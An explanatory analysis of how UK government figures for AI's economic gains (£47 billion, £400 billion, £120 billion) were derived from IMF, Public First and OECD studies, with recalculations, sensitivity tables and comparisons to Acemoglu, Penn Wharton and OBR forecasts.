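The UK government published the £47 billion figure in *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), its press release for the launch of Clifford's plan, which contained the £400 billion figure, on 13 January 2025. The release credits the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with an estimate that AI, "if fully embraced", could boost productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. It values these gains at "up to an average £47 billion to the UK each year over a decade". The release doesn't show the calculation behind the £47 billion or name an IMF publication alongside it.

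### How the IMF reached 1.5 points

The estimate almost certainly comes from *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth*, a chapter of the IMF's April 2024 *World Economic Outlook*. In a two-page box, the IMF economist Marina Tavares estimated the UK's productivity gains from AI at 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year. The government used the top of that range.

Tavares started from each job's exposure to AI and its complementarity, which is the likelihood that AI would help the worker instead of replacing them. Complementarity is higher for managers and professionals than for clerical staff. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, and AI should make workers more productive in half of those. In the other half, it could automate tasks and reduce the demand for labour.

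She then put these properties into a model of the British economy. The IMF chose Britain because it is highly exposed to AI and has the data on household assets that the model needed. AI affects output in the model in three ways: it takes over some tasks from people, it makes workers in complementary jobs more productive, and it may raise overall productivity, which encourages firms to invest and hire.

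In the first of the box's two scenarios, with strong complementarity alone, output eventually rises by almost 10%. In the second, AI also raises productivity generally, and output rises by 16%. Tavares did not explain how she converted these totals to annual rates, but spreading them evenly over ten years reproduces her range. Growth of 0.9% a year for ten years comes to a little over 9%, and 1.5% a year comes to 16%.

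The 1.5 points therefore depend on an assumption about how powerful AI is, whereas the government's condition is that the UK fully embraces AI. Nothing in the box suggests that a country in the 0.9% scenario could move to 1.5% by adopting AI more enthusiastically.

The annual rate also requires the whole 16% to arrive within a decade, but the IMF wrote only that the gains come "primarily" in the first ten years. If four-fifths of the gains came in that period, the rate would be about 1.2% a year.

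Most of the 16% comes from investment. Total factor productivity rises by only about 4% in the same scenario. The rest is largely capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment, software and computing power. This raises labour productivity, but firms have to pay for the capital and replace it when it wears out. Treating the 1.5 points as growth in total factor productivity would overstate that growth about fourfold.

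The press release introduces the estimate with a promise of "more money in the pockets of working people". The IMF expected all workers' incomes to rise, but by 2% for those on low incomes and almost 14% for those on high incomes. Tavares concluded that income inequality would increase, but the government omitted this conclusion when it cited the estimate.

### Two readings of the £47 billion

"£47 billion a year" could describe a growing gain or a flat one. If the gain grows, AI adds roughly another £47 billion to annual output each year, so after ten years the economy produces some £470 billion a year more than it would have without AI. If the gain is flat, annual output is £47 billion higher than it would have been without AI in every year of the decade.

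The table shows the extra output under both readings, and at the IMF's lower rate for comparison. The calculations start from GVA of £2,568 billion in 2024 and assume that the baseline grows by 1.7% a year until 2034 and that hours worked do not change. With 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, the extra output after n years is £2,568 billion × (1.032ⁿ − 1.017ⁿ).

| Reading | Extra output in 2025 | Extra output in 2030 | Extra output in 2034 | Ten-year total |
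|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing gain, 1.5 points a year | £39bn | £261bn | £479bn | £2.5tn |
| Growing gain, 0.9 points a year | £23bn | £154bn | £280bn | £1.4tn |
| Flat gain of £47bn | £47bn | £47bn | £47bn | £0.5tn |

If the gain grows by 1.5 points a year, extra output reaches £479 billion in the tenth year. That is an average increase of £48 billion a year, very close to the government's £47 billion. The small difference could come from the starting year, the growth forecast or the use of GDP instead of GVA. This reading also explains why the government wrote "average", a word it would not need for a flat gain. Each year's 1.5 points is worth more as the economy grows, rising from about £39 billion in the first year to £58 billion in the last.

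This match is not proof, because a single rise of 1.5% would also be worth about £42 billion a year over the decade, or somewhat more if measured against GDP. The official wording is better evidence. The press release refers to 1.5 percentage points "a year", which would not describe a one-off rise. Nine days later Lord Vallance, a minister at DSIT, told the Lords in a written answer that the IMF's 1.5 points would mean "more than doubling our growth rate since 2010", which makes sense only if the boost recurs every year. Official sources thus support a gain that grows each year, although none of them gives the resulting £470 billion.

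The £47 billion in the press release is the average amount by which the annual gain increases each year, but most people would read it as the annual gain itself, just as they would take a pay rise "worth an average of £1,000 a year over a decade" to mean £10,000 in total. On that reading, AI would bring the UK £470 billion over ten years. An increase of 1.5 percentage points a year would bring about £2.5 trillion, or an average of £245 billion a year, which is about five times as much.

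For extra output to average £47 billion over the decade, AI would need to add only about 0.3 points a year to growth. The consultancy BCG made a similar conversion in its own work on the UK, equating 0.3 points a year with a cumulative £400 billion over a decade, or £40 billion a year on average. (That £400 billion has nothing to do with Public First's.)

The IMF-based figure is more optimistic than the government's later estimate if the gain is read as growing each year, and less optimistic if it is read as a flat £47 billion. A gain that grows by 1.5 percentage points a year would make the economy about 9%, or £261 billion, larger than the baseline by 2030. That is more than twice the £120 billion that DSIT later adopted as its central estimate. A flat £47 billion would be less than 2% of the baseline and below the bottom of DSIT's range.

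### What IMF staff estimated in 2026

IMF staff have since produced a lower estimate for the UK. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI will raise output by about 3% within five years and 8% within ten. It puts the gain in total factor productivity after ten years at 1.4%, compared with almost 4% in the more optimistic scenario of 2024. Emma Rockall, one of the paper's four co-authors, had also worked on the modelling behind the 2024 box.

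In the newer model, firms compare the cost of using AI for each task with the wages of the people who do it now, and automate first where the saving is largest. Bellon and colleagues set the average cost saving at 27%, based on experiments with workers. They assumed that AI would spread twice as fast as earlier automation of routine work, taking 17 years to have its full effect. As AI gets cheaper, firms automate more tasks and invest in the computing and organisation they need to do so, which is why output rises so much more than total factor productivity.

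An 8% gain over ten years is about 0.8% a year, roughly half the rate the government quoted and slightly less than the bottom of the 2024 range. Part of the difference is timing, because the 8% is the gain ten years into a 17-year transition and the 16% is the gain at the end. Policy changes would not close the gap within the decade. Bellon and colleagues estimated that halving the regulatory constraints on AI and training or recruiting many more specialists could together increase the gain by two-thirds, which would bring it to about 13%.

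In the newer model, less than two-fifths of the ten-year gain arrives in the first five years. If those years run from 2025 to 2030, a 3% gain is worth about £85 billion in 2030, within DSIT's range of £55–140 billion. Applying the same timing to the 16% gain estimated in 2024 gives 6% in 2030, or about £170 billion. The £261 billion in the table assumes an equal boost each year, so it is probably too high for 2030 even under the IMF's most optimistic scenario.

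For the 2026 estimate, Bellon and colleagues also made the generous assumptions that the UK would fix its problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing firms, and that AI would keep getting much cheaper. They noted that the rise in output may overstate the gain in domestic value added where British firms buy AI services from abroad. They described their results as an illustration of what different policies could do, not a forecast.

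On the other hand, the experiments behind the 27% date from 2023 and tested much weaker AI than firms can buy now. The model also leaves out most of the ways AI could change the structure of the economy, and the possibility that AI speeds up innovation. Bellon and colleagues accepted that current estimates could prove too low if AI does speed up innovation. The studies they reviewed put the gain in total factor productivity over a decade anywhere from below 1% to 35%, so the estimate depends far more on which study is used than on any refinement of the arithmetic.

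The paper thanks participants in a seminar with the Treasury and DSIT for their comments, so officials had a chance to learn of the lower estimate early.

### Why nobody reconciled the two figures

The two January 2025 figures conflict when converted to the same measure. To produce an extra £400 billion in 2030, AI would have to add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth from 2025, but the IMF's most optimistic scenario has it adding 1.5. At that rate, extra output would not pass £400 billion a year until 2033, three years later than Clifford stated.

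This was hard to see because one figure was a lump sum "by 2030" and the other a yearly average "over a decade", which left no obvious point at which to compare them. The £400 billion is the gain in one year, so it isn't comparable to the £470 billion you get by adding up ten years at £47 billion, although the totals look similar. Adding them up this way also wrongly treats the £47 billion as a flat gain.

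Clifford took his figure from Public First, while the government took the one in its press release from the IMF. In his foreword to the government's formal response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan and promised to take its recommendations forward, but he did not mention either estimate.

Neither the £400 billion nor the £47 billion fed into the government's budget forecasts. Those forecasts need a single path for productivity, so using either figure would have meant choosing between them. Publishing them in a plan and a press release did not require that choice. Parallel Parliament's *Economic Situation* (2025) records that an MP asked in July 2025 whether the Treasury had modelled AI's possible effects on the public finances. Emma Reynolds replied for the department that assessing the economic and fiscal outlook was the job of the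 Office for Budget Responsibility.

The government was still using the IMF's 1.5-point figure after almost six months. In June 2025 a peer asked what assessment it had made of the effect of AI adoption on growth. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, cited the IMF's rate in his answer on 8 July, with the condition "if we embrace it fully and safely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025). By November, DSIT was citing the OECD's range instead. Narayan mentioned neither the IMF nor the £47 billion in the October 2026 answer recorded by UK Parliament.

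## The OECD study behind the 0.4 to 1.3 point range

The range that DSIT was citing by November 2025 comes from four OECD economists. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could add to labour productivity in the G7 countries over ten years. Their estimate for the UK was 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The study, published in June 2025, carries the usual disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

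### How the formula works

The method comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he treated the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying bricks, and asked how much AI would reduce the cost of each. Under Hulten's theorem, a small saving on one task raises productivity across the economy by that saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP.

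The OECD economists reduced this to three numbers multiplied together:

Gain in total factor productivity = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms adopting

The gain per task is how much more productive workers become when they use AI for a task it suits. Experiments had found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Filippucci and colleagues used 30%, the average of the three most precise results, because experiments may concentrate on work where AI does unusually well.

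The share of tasks exposed is the share that people could do much faster with AI's help. The ratings of which tasks are exposed come from Eloundou and colleagues, whose approach Public First had also followed for Microsoft. *AI Meets Trade*, a follow-up study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), explains that the OECD economists used ratings by people instead of GPT-4's, which were somewhat sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

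In the study, a firm counts as adopting AI only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, such as producing goods or serving customers. Occasional use, such as drafting an email, does not count. In 2024, about 3% of European firms met that standard, while 14% used AI for some purpose.

If AI could speed up half of all tasks and 40% of firms adopted it, it would speed up 20% of the economy's work. If that work became 30% more productive, total factor productivity would rise by 6%. An error in any of the three numbers changes the result in the same proportion, so if only 20% of firms adopted AI, the gain would be 3%.

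### Sectors, investment and shrinking shares

Industries differ in how much AI can help them. In finance, IT, telecoms, publishing and professional services, AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks, depending on the software available. In farming, mining and construction, the figure is between 10% and 30%. Filippucci and colleagues therefore applied the formula to each sector separately, and the national result depends on each sector's share of the economy. The table shows this calculation for an invented economy with two sectors.

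| Sector | Share of economy | Tasks exposed | Firms adopting | Productivity gain at 30% per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office services | 40% | 60% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Everything else | 60% | 20% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 36% | 38% | 4.7% |

Multiplying the national averages together would give 4.1%. The calculation by sector gives a higher figure because the sector with the most exposed tasks also has the most firms using AI.

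The next step allows for capital deepening, since firms buy more equipment when their workers become more productive. Filippucci and colleagues multiplied the gain in total factor productivity by 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity, a step they call "simplistic". BCG used a similar conversion for its own UK estimate, and its *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* shows that the 1.5 is one divided by labour's share of income, which is about two-thirds. In the invented economy, the multiplier turns 4.7% into 7%, or about 0.7 points a year for ten years.

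An effect that economists call Baumol's disease, after William Baumol, could also slow growth. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people won't necessarily buy much more of it. They may then spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on things like haircuts and building work, where productivity has hardly changed. In the invented economy, if office services average 35% of spending over the decade instead of 40%, the gain in total factor productivity drops from 4.7% to 4.3%.

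Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) modelled this drag in *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier study of the US. They also included an opposing effect, since cheaper legal advice lowers costs for every firm that buys it. In their main scenarios, AI added 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to American labour productivity. When they presented the work in May 2025, they illustrated the drag with American computer and electronics manufacturing between 1995 and 2007 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025). Total factor productivity in the industry rose by around 800%, but the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

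The drag is worse when workers can't easily change industry. If lawyers stay in law while AI multiplies what each can produce, the price of legal advice has to fall further to attract enough customers, and law's share of spending shrinks more. Filippucci and colleagues describe their G7 estimates as the product of the three components, and treat uneven growth between sectors as a risk that retraining and well-functioning capital markets could reduce. A severe drag would therefore push the UK's gain below the published figures.

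### The three scenarios

Nobody knows how fast firms will adopt AI, so the OECD economists based their three scenarios on how fast earlier technologies spread. Ten years after an easy-to-use version of each appeared, about 23% of American firms had electricity, about 40% had computers and the internet, and 60% of people had mobile phones. Each technology spread along an S-curve. The scenarios start from UK adoption of 5% in 2024, and each follows one of these curves.

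| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of adoption | Electricity | Computers and internet | Mobile phones |
| AI capability | Language models of 2023 | The same models with extra software | The same models with extra software |
| UK firms adopting by 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Tasks exposed (implied) | about 30% | about 48% | about 50% |
| Extra UK labour productivity growth a year | 0.39 points | 0.97 points | 1.27 points |
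| Total after ten years | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |

The exposed shares are calculated by working backwards. In the medium scenario, for example, dividing 10.1% by the investment multiplier of 1.5 gives a gain of about 6.8% in total factor productivity. Dividing that by 30% and by 47% gives 48%. The medium and fast scenarios should have the same exposure. The small gap between them may arise because DSIT had to read the UK's adoption rates off a chart in the study, according to *AI Skills Boost*.

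Faster adoption alone accounts for less than half of the difference between the slow and medium results, although the government labels the scenarios by speed of adoption and Narayan called £120 billion the "central adoption estimate". With medium adoption and the capabilities of the slow scenario, the UK would gain about 0.6 points a year. The rest of the rise to 0.97 comes from assuming that developers build software that makes the 2023 models useful for many more tasks.

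The results also include gains that firms had already made by 2024. The 2025 study counts the full effect of 47% adoption, although 5% of firms were already using AI at the start. In the follow-up, Filippucci and colleagues counted only the rise in adoption. On that basis, the UK's medium result would be about 0.87 points a year and the slow one about 0.33. They also warned that their estimates "should not be simply added to existing growth projections", which usually allow for some technological progress already. DSIT added the gain to an existing forecast when converting it into pounds.

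Even the medium result would be a large change by historical standards. To reach it, the UK would have to gain nearly as much from AI as the US did from computers and the internet, which added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. They added much less in Europe.

### Why the UK scores above Italy and Japan

The UK and the US have the highest range in the G7, at 0.4 to 1.3 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The difference is partly due to what each country produces. The five most exposed sectors make up about 23% of the British economy and a quarter of the American one, but only around 15% in Italy, Japan and Germany, which rely more on manufacturing or personal services.

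The other reason is that adoption differs between countries. Filippucci and colleagues expect between 30% and about 60% of firms in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. In the follow-up study, adoption explains more of the variation between countries than the mix of industries does. If every country adopted AI as widely as the US, even those that gain least would gain about 0.7 points a year instead of 0.1.

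The UK's high score is less certain than it looks because the 5% starting adoption rate is an estimate rather than a survey result. The OECD economists considered British and Japanese adoption data too different from other countries' to use, so they estimated both countries' rates from their digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The UK's large service sector therefore raises its score twice, because more of its tasks are exposed to AI and because the estimate assumes that such an economy adopts AI sooner.

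A small error in the 2024 adoption rate would grow by 2034. If adoption follows a standard logistic curve that levels off at 100%, the rise from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034 fixes the curve's steepness. With the same steepness, adoption would reach only 34% in 2034 if it started at 3%, and 56% if it started at 7%. The medium result would then range from about 0.7 to 1.1 points a year.

About 40% of British exports come from the five sectors most exposed to AI, and Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to lower the world prices of what those sectors sell. A London consultancy that can finish a project faster may have to charge its foreign clients less. Some of the UK's productivity gain would then go to customers abroad, which a productivity figure doesn't show. The UK still ranks among the countries with the largest gains in real income, partly because it sells more when its prices fall and partly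 because imports get cheaper too. Cheaper imports alone would do little for incomes, which would grow by only about 0.03 percentage points a year more in a typical OECD country that did not adopt AI while every other country did.

### Why other forecasters get much less

Acemoglu's formula is much the same, but he expects AI to raise total factor productivity in the US by only about 0.55% over a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still held to that figure in June 2026. His estimate implies that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

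In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a projection for the US, Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Arnon used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and a timetable for adoption. He estimated that AI would make productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. He projected that the boost to growth would peak at about 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s and then fade.

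| | Acemoglu (US) | Penn Wharton (US) | OECD, medium scenario (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 40% | about 48% |
| Share of exposed work that AI affects | 23% | 23%, reached gradually | 47% |
| Saving or gain per task | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 30% |
| What the saving applies to | Labour only | Labour only | Labour and equipment |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.55% in ten years | 1.5% by 2035 | about 6.8% by 2034 |

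Acemoglu's inputs, with labour's share of costs at 57%, multiply to about 0.7%. (He lowers this to 0.55% because he expects smaller gains on tasks where success is hard to measure.) The OECD's medium result for the UK is almost ten times that 0.7%. Exposure accounts for a factor of 2.4, use of AI for a factor of 2, and the treatment of equipment for a factor of 1.75. The small difference in gain per task accounts for the rest, so the disagreement is not mainly about how well AI performs in experiments.

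Arnon makes a good case that Acemoglu's exposure figure is too low. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do, and gave a score of 0.5 to the group where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do exactly half and left the group out, so he counted only tasks where AI could do at least 90%. Arnon included the group and gave more weight to tasks in the 90–99% group, which doubled the exposed share to 40%. With this change alone, Acemoglu's inputs would give a gain of 1.4%. The OECD economists used a looser test from the same research, counting a task as exposed if AI would make it much faster, even if AI couldn't do most of the work.

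The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that Acemoglu and Arnon expect firms to find worth automating. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, the technology that recognises objects in images. Using computer vision to inspect bread may require cameras and a specially trained system, whereas a firm that wants help with its letters can subscribe to a chatbot. The 23% could therefore be much too low for language models, whose cost for a given quality has also fallen by about 80% in two years. The OECD's 47% also has a weakness, because it is a share of firms and the formula assumes that a firm that adopts AI uses it for every exposed task. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud might still write all its reports without it.

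The treatment of equipment is the least visible of the three differences. The OECD economists reason that if an analyst finishes a report in less time, the firm also needs the analyst's desk and computer for less time. They therefore count the whole 30% gain on a task as a gain in total factor productivity, then multiply it by 1.5 to account for investment, which gives a 45% rise in output per worker. If AI makes only labour more productive, as Acemoglu and Arnon assume, the standard calculation gives a long-run rise of 30%, with the extra investment already included. On that assumption, the UK's medium result would fall from 0.97 to about 0.66 points a year.

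Acemoglu's estimate looks too low on exposure and probably on the share of tasks worth automating. The OECD's medium result looks generous on equipment and on how fully firms use AI once they adopt it. Penn Wharton's projection lies between them but is much closer to Acemoglu's. Arnon assumed that the saving per task would grow as AI improved, and that the share of the economy AI affects would rise to about 15% over two decades, but these gains come too late to add much by 2035.

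### If AI keeps getting better

All the OECD scenarios assume the language models of 2023. The "expanded capabilities" in the medium and fast scenarios come only from software built around those models, such as a program that lets a chatbot search a company's files. By late 2026 this assumption was badly out of date. AI systems could independently complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The early experiments had mostly tested assistants that suggested a reply to a customer or the next few lines of code.

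The slow scenario is the most out of date, because it leaves out even the extra software, which firms can now buy. If adoption stays slow but exposure is as wide as in the other scenarios, the UK's result rises from 0.39 to about 0.63 points a year. The bottom of the government's range therefore depends on AI being less useful than it already is. For productivity to grow by only 0.39 points a year, firms would have to adopt AI more slowly than they adopted electricity, or gain less from each task than the experiments found.

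Better models could also raise the gain per task. A gain of 60% instead of 30% would bring the medium result to about 1.9 points a year. There is some evidence for larger gains, including a 2025 study of legal work, cited by Filippucci and colleagues, that found improvements of 34% to 140%. Based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects that future models will raise productivity on such tasks by 175%, and uses this figure in Acemoglu's formula in place of his 27%.

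That calculation multiplies 175% by the 19.9% of tasks that are exposed and by labour's 57% share of costs, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. It leaves out the share of exposed tasks worth automating, which Acemoglu puts at 23%. It also uses a rise in output as if it were a saving in cost. Workers who produce 175% more reduce the labour cost of each report by 64%. Correcting both problems gives a gain of about 1.7%, which is still more than twice the result from Acemoglu's original inputs.

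The formula itself may be too narrow, because it counts cheaper ways of doing existing tasks but leaves out new products and faster scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper and argues that a modest shift towards computer-driven research could double productivity growth. The OECD economists accept that long-run growth depends heavily on whether AI boosts innovation, but their UK rates don't include this effect. The omission probably matters less for 2030 than for later decades, because discoveries take years to become widely used by firms.

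The Government Office for Science has also published *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which describes five possible versions of 2030, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". It offers them as a shared starting point for planning across departments, not as predictions or government policy.

The main argument for keeping the OECD's figures is that firms don't adopt AI just because models improve. A hospital or an insurer has to organise its data, train its staff and redesign its procedures before AI can do much of its core work. Filippucci and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which many firms were experimenting with AI but few had got beyond pilot projects. Productivity may even grow slowly at first, while firms reorganise, and speed up later. The economists therefore treat the medium scenario as the central case despite the falling cost of AI.

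The reply is right about timing, but adoption depends partly on capability. Firms need to redesign less around a system that can complete a whole job than around one that helps with a single step, and they have more reason to adopt AI when it does more for them. Business adoption rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the US. If it continues along that curve, about 60% of firms will use AI in their core business within ten years, as in the fast scenario.

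More capable AI can also make up for slow adoption. If only 30% of British firms adopt AI by 2034, as in the slow scenario, but they have the extra software and gain 60% on each exposed task, productivity growth would rise by about 1.2 points a year. That is almost as much as in the fast scenario, where twice as many firms use AI.

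## How DSIT turned the OECD's rates into £120 billion

The OECD economists estimated average growth rates for a decade. DSIT wanted a sum of money for a single year, 2030, so its analysts also had to decide how much of the ten-year gain would have arrived by then and how large the economy would be. *AI Skills Boost* sets out their working in five equations, using the medium case as the example.

### The five equations

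Equation 1 gives the adoption rate in 2030. DSIT took the OECD's starting point of 5% of firms in 2024 and its medium figure of 47% in 2034, and assumed that adoption grows by the same percentage every year in between. That works out at about 25% a year. After six years:

5% × (47% / 5%)^(6/10) = 19.2%

Equation 2 divides the adoption rate in 2030 (19.2%) by the rate in 2034 (47%), which gives 40.8%. DSIT assumed that the same share of the productivity gain would arrive by 2030.

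Equation 3 compounds growth of 0.97% a year to get the full ten-year gain, 10.1% by 2034. Equation 4 multiplies this by 40.8%, so labour productivity in 2030 is 4.1% higher than it would have been without AI.

Equation 5 turns the percentage into money. DSIT multiplied 4.1% by its baseline of £2,840 billion for GVA in 2030 and got £117 billion. (The rounded figures give £116 billion, so DSIT evidently kept the decimals.)

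DSIT published the working for the medium case only, but the same equations reproduce both ends of its range.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopting by 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Firms adopting by 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of the ten-year gain that has arrived by 2030 | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Ten-year gain in productivity | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
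| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55bn | £117bn | £141bn |

By 2030, the share of firms that have adopted AI is only 3 percentage points higher in the rapid case than in the medium case, and a smaller share of the eventual gain has arrived than in the slow case. This follows from the assumption of constant percentage growth, under which a path that ends higher has a larger share of its rise near the end. For the same reason, the rapid gain is only 2.6 times the slow one in 2030, compared with 3.4 times in 2034.

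All these sums are in 2024 prices, because the growth forecast behind the baseline excludes inflation. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects prices across the economy to rise by about 12% between 2025 and 2030. In 2030 prices, the same gain would be at least £130 billion.

### What happens when the assumptions change

DSIT called the estimate "highly uncertain" but did not publish any tests of it. The table below shows the results of rerunning DSIT's equations for the medium case with one assumption changed at a time. Only the first row is DSIT's own result.

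| Assumption | Gain in 2030 | Extra GVA in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | 4.1% | £117bn |
| Adoption rises in a straight line | 6.5% | £185bn |
| Adoption follows an S-curve that levels off at 60% of firms | 5.9% | £166bn |
| Adoption follows an S-curve that levels off at 100% of firms | 4.8% | £136bn |
| The gain arrives a year after adoption | 3.3% | £94bn |
| The gain arrives two years after adoption | 2.6% | £75bn |
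| AI adds nothing in 2024, but the ten-year gain is still 10.1% | 3.4% | £97bn |
| Only adoption after 2024 counts | 3.1% | £87bn |

The 2030 estimate depends most on the shape of the adoption path. If adoption rises in a straight line from 5% to 47%, it reaches 30.2% by 2030, and almost two-thirds of the ten-year gain has arrived by then, compared with two-fifths in DSIT's estimate. That makes the estimate for 2030 more than 50% larger than DSIT's, with the same starting point, end point and ten-year gain.

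A straight line isn't realistic, since new technologies usually spread slowly at first. The OECD economists modelled their scenarios on technologies that spread along an S-curve, but DSIT assumed that adoption grows by a constant 25% a year, which would take it past 100% of firms by 2038. DSIT's path stops in 2034, before reaching that point. It still delays more of the gain than the two S-curves in the table do, so DSIT was cautious about timing.

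DSIT was less cautious in assuming that productivity rises as soon as a firm adopts AI. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published on the same day as DSIT's explainer, warns that firms are likely to need time to adjust, which may temporarily slow measured productivity. Because adoption grows by a quarter each year on DSIT's path, each year of delay between adoption and the productivity gain cuts the 2030 estimate by a fifth.

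The formula also contains a mistake, or at least an inconsistency. In 2024, at the start of the ten-year period, 5% of firms have adopted AI, which is 10.6% of the 2034 level. The equations therefore give a 1.1% productivity gain from AI in 2024, worth about £28 billion. DSIT added this gain to the 2024 GVA figure, but that figure is an estimate of what the economy actually produced, so it already includes anything AI had contributed.

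One of two ways to correct this is to keep the OECD's 10.1% but spread it over the rise in adoption from 5% to 47%. Adoption covers 34% of that rise by 2030, which gives £97 billion. The same correction changes the range from £55–140 billion to roughly £44–120 billion, so the government's central estimate is now at the top.

The other correction also removes the early adopters' share from the ten-year gain, as Filippucci and colleagues did in their follow-up study, and gives a medium estimate of £87 billion. It is the better correction if the 10.1% is the effect of 47% of firms using AI compared with none, as in the OECD formula.

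Some of these changes offset each other. Replacing DSIT's path with the S-curve that levels off at 100% and spreading the 10.1% over the rise in adoption gives £118 billion, almost exactly the published figure. So £120 billion is a reasonable result for the OECD's medium scenario, but other defensible choices would have given between about £75 billion and £165 billion.

### The same calculation for 2034

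More than half of the gain in DSIT's medium case comes after 2030. AI adds about 0.8 percentage points to growth in 2030 and about 1.9 points in 2034, which is twice the OECD's average for the decade. An estimate for 2034 would therefore be much higher.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) forecasts that the economy's potential output will be growing by 1.5% a year by 2030. If DSIT's baseline grows at that rate for four more years, it rises from £2,840 billion in 2030 to about £3,010 billion in 2034. The whole ten-year gain has arrived by then, so extra GVA is about £120 billion in the slow case, £305 billion in the medium case and £405 billion in the rapid case.

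Moving the medium case from 2030 to 2034 closes about two-thirds of the gap between the government's figure and Public First's, and switching to the rapid case closes the rest. This does not make £400 billion a sound estimate for 2030, the year Public First and Clifford gave. On DSIT's method, the UK would not reach it until 2034, and only if 60% of firms were using AI in their core business by then. Counting only adoption after 2024 lowers the rapid case to about £370 billion.

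In the slow case, where AI spreads through British firms as slowly as electricity did, the extra £120 billion comes in 2034 instead of 2030.

### The OBR's baseline

DSIT took its growth forecast from the OBR's March 2025 outlook. By the time the explainer came out in January 2026, the OBR had published a newer outlook, in which it cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year.

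The change hardly affects the £117 billion. The OBR also raised its estimate of how much the economy was already producing, so its forecast for the level of potential output in 2029 stayed about the same. The annual growth rates in the November forecast, reprinted by the housing body CIH, compound to 9.2% between 2024 and 2030, compared with DSIT's 10.6%. That reduces the baseline to about £2,805 billion and the AI gain to £116 billion. The March 2026 growth rates, listed in AJ Bell's *OBR lowers GDP outlook and sees CPI on target in 2026* (2026), give nearly the same result. The OBR's October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) again leaves GDP in 2030 broadly unchanged.

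Changing the baseline has little effect on the estimate, because the gain is a percentage of the baseline. If the economy turns out 1% smaller than forecast, the gain shrinks by 1%, or just over £1 billion, but the economy itself is £28 billion smaller. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) includes a case in which productivity stays as weak as it was in 2024, leaving it 3.2% below the March forecast by 2029. A shortfall of that size would cost about £90 billion a year, most of what DSIT expects from AI. The £120 billion is the difference AI makes, so the UK could gain all of it and still be only slightly better off than forecast.

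A harder problem is that a baseline may already include some of AI's effect. In March 2025, the OBR assumed that growth in total factor productivity would return to halfway between its averages before and after the 2008 financial crisis. That assumption implies some benefit from new technology, since the earlier average includes the years when computers and the internet spread. There is no way to tell how much of that benefit would come from AI.

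By November the OBR had made AI an explicit part of its forecast. In its central estimate, AI's contribution to annual productivity growth rises to 0.2 percentage points by 2030. If the contribution rises evenly from zero in 2025, AI makes the economy about 0.6%, or £17 billion, larger in 2030. Adding DSIT's gain to this newer forecast would count that £17 billion twice.

The double counting is small, but DSIT's estimates are far higher than the OBR's. The OBR expects AI to add about £17 billion to output in 2030, less than a third of the £55 billion in DSIT's slow case and about a seventh of its central estimate. Even in the slow case, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2030, compared with 0.2 in the OBR's forecast. The government bases its tax and spending plans on the OBR's forecasts, so it plans for a much smaller gain from AI than it announces.

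Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period. DSIT's rate for 2030 is the same, but the OBR's figure is an upper estimate and applies several years later.

The OBR may be too cautious. In October 2026 it left its assumption for total factor productivity unchanged, but said wider adoption of AI might push growth above the forecast. In the same document, it cited an official survey in which 30% of businesses were using AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier. That is growth of about 41% a year, well above the 28% in DSIT's rapid case. However, the survey counts any use of AI, so its figure can rise without any change in the core-business use that the OECD's rates measure.

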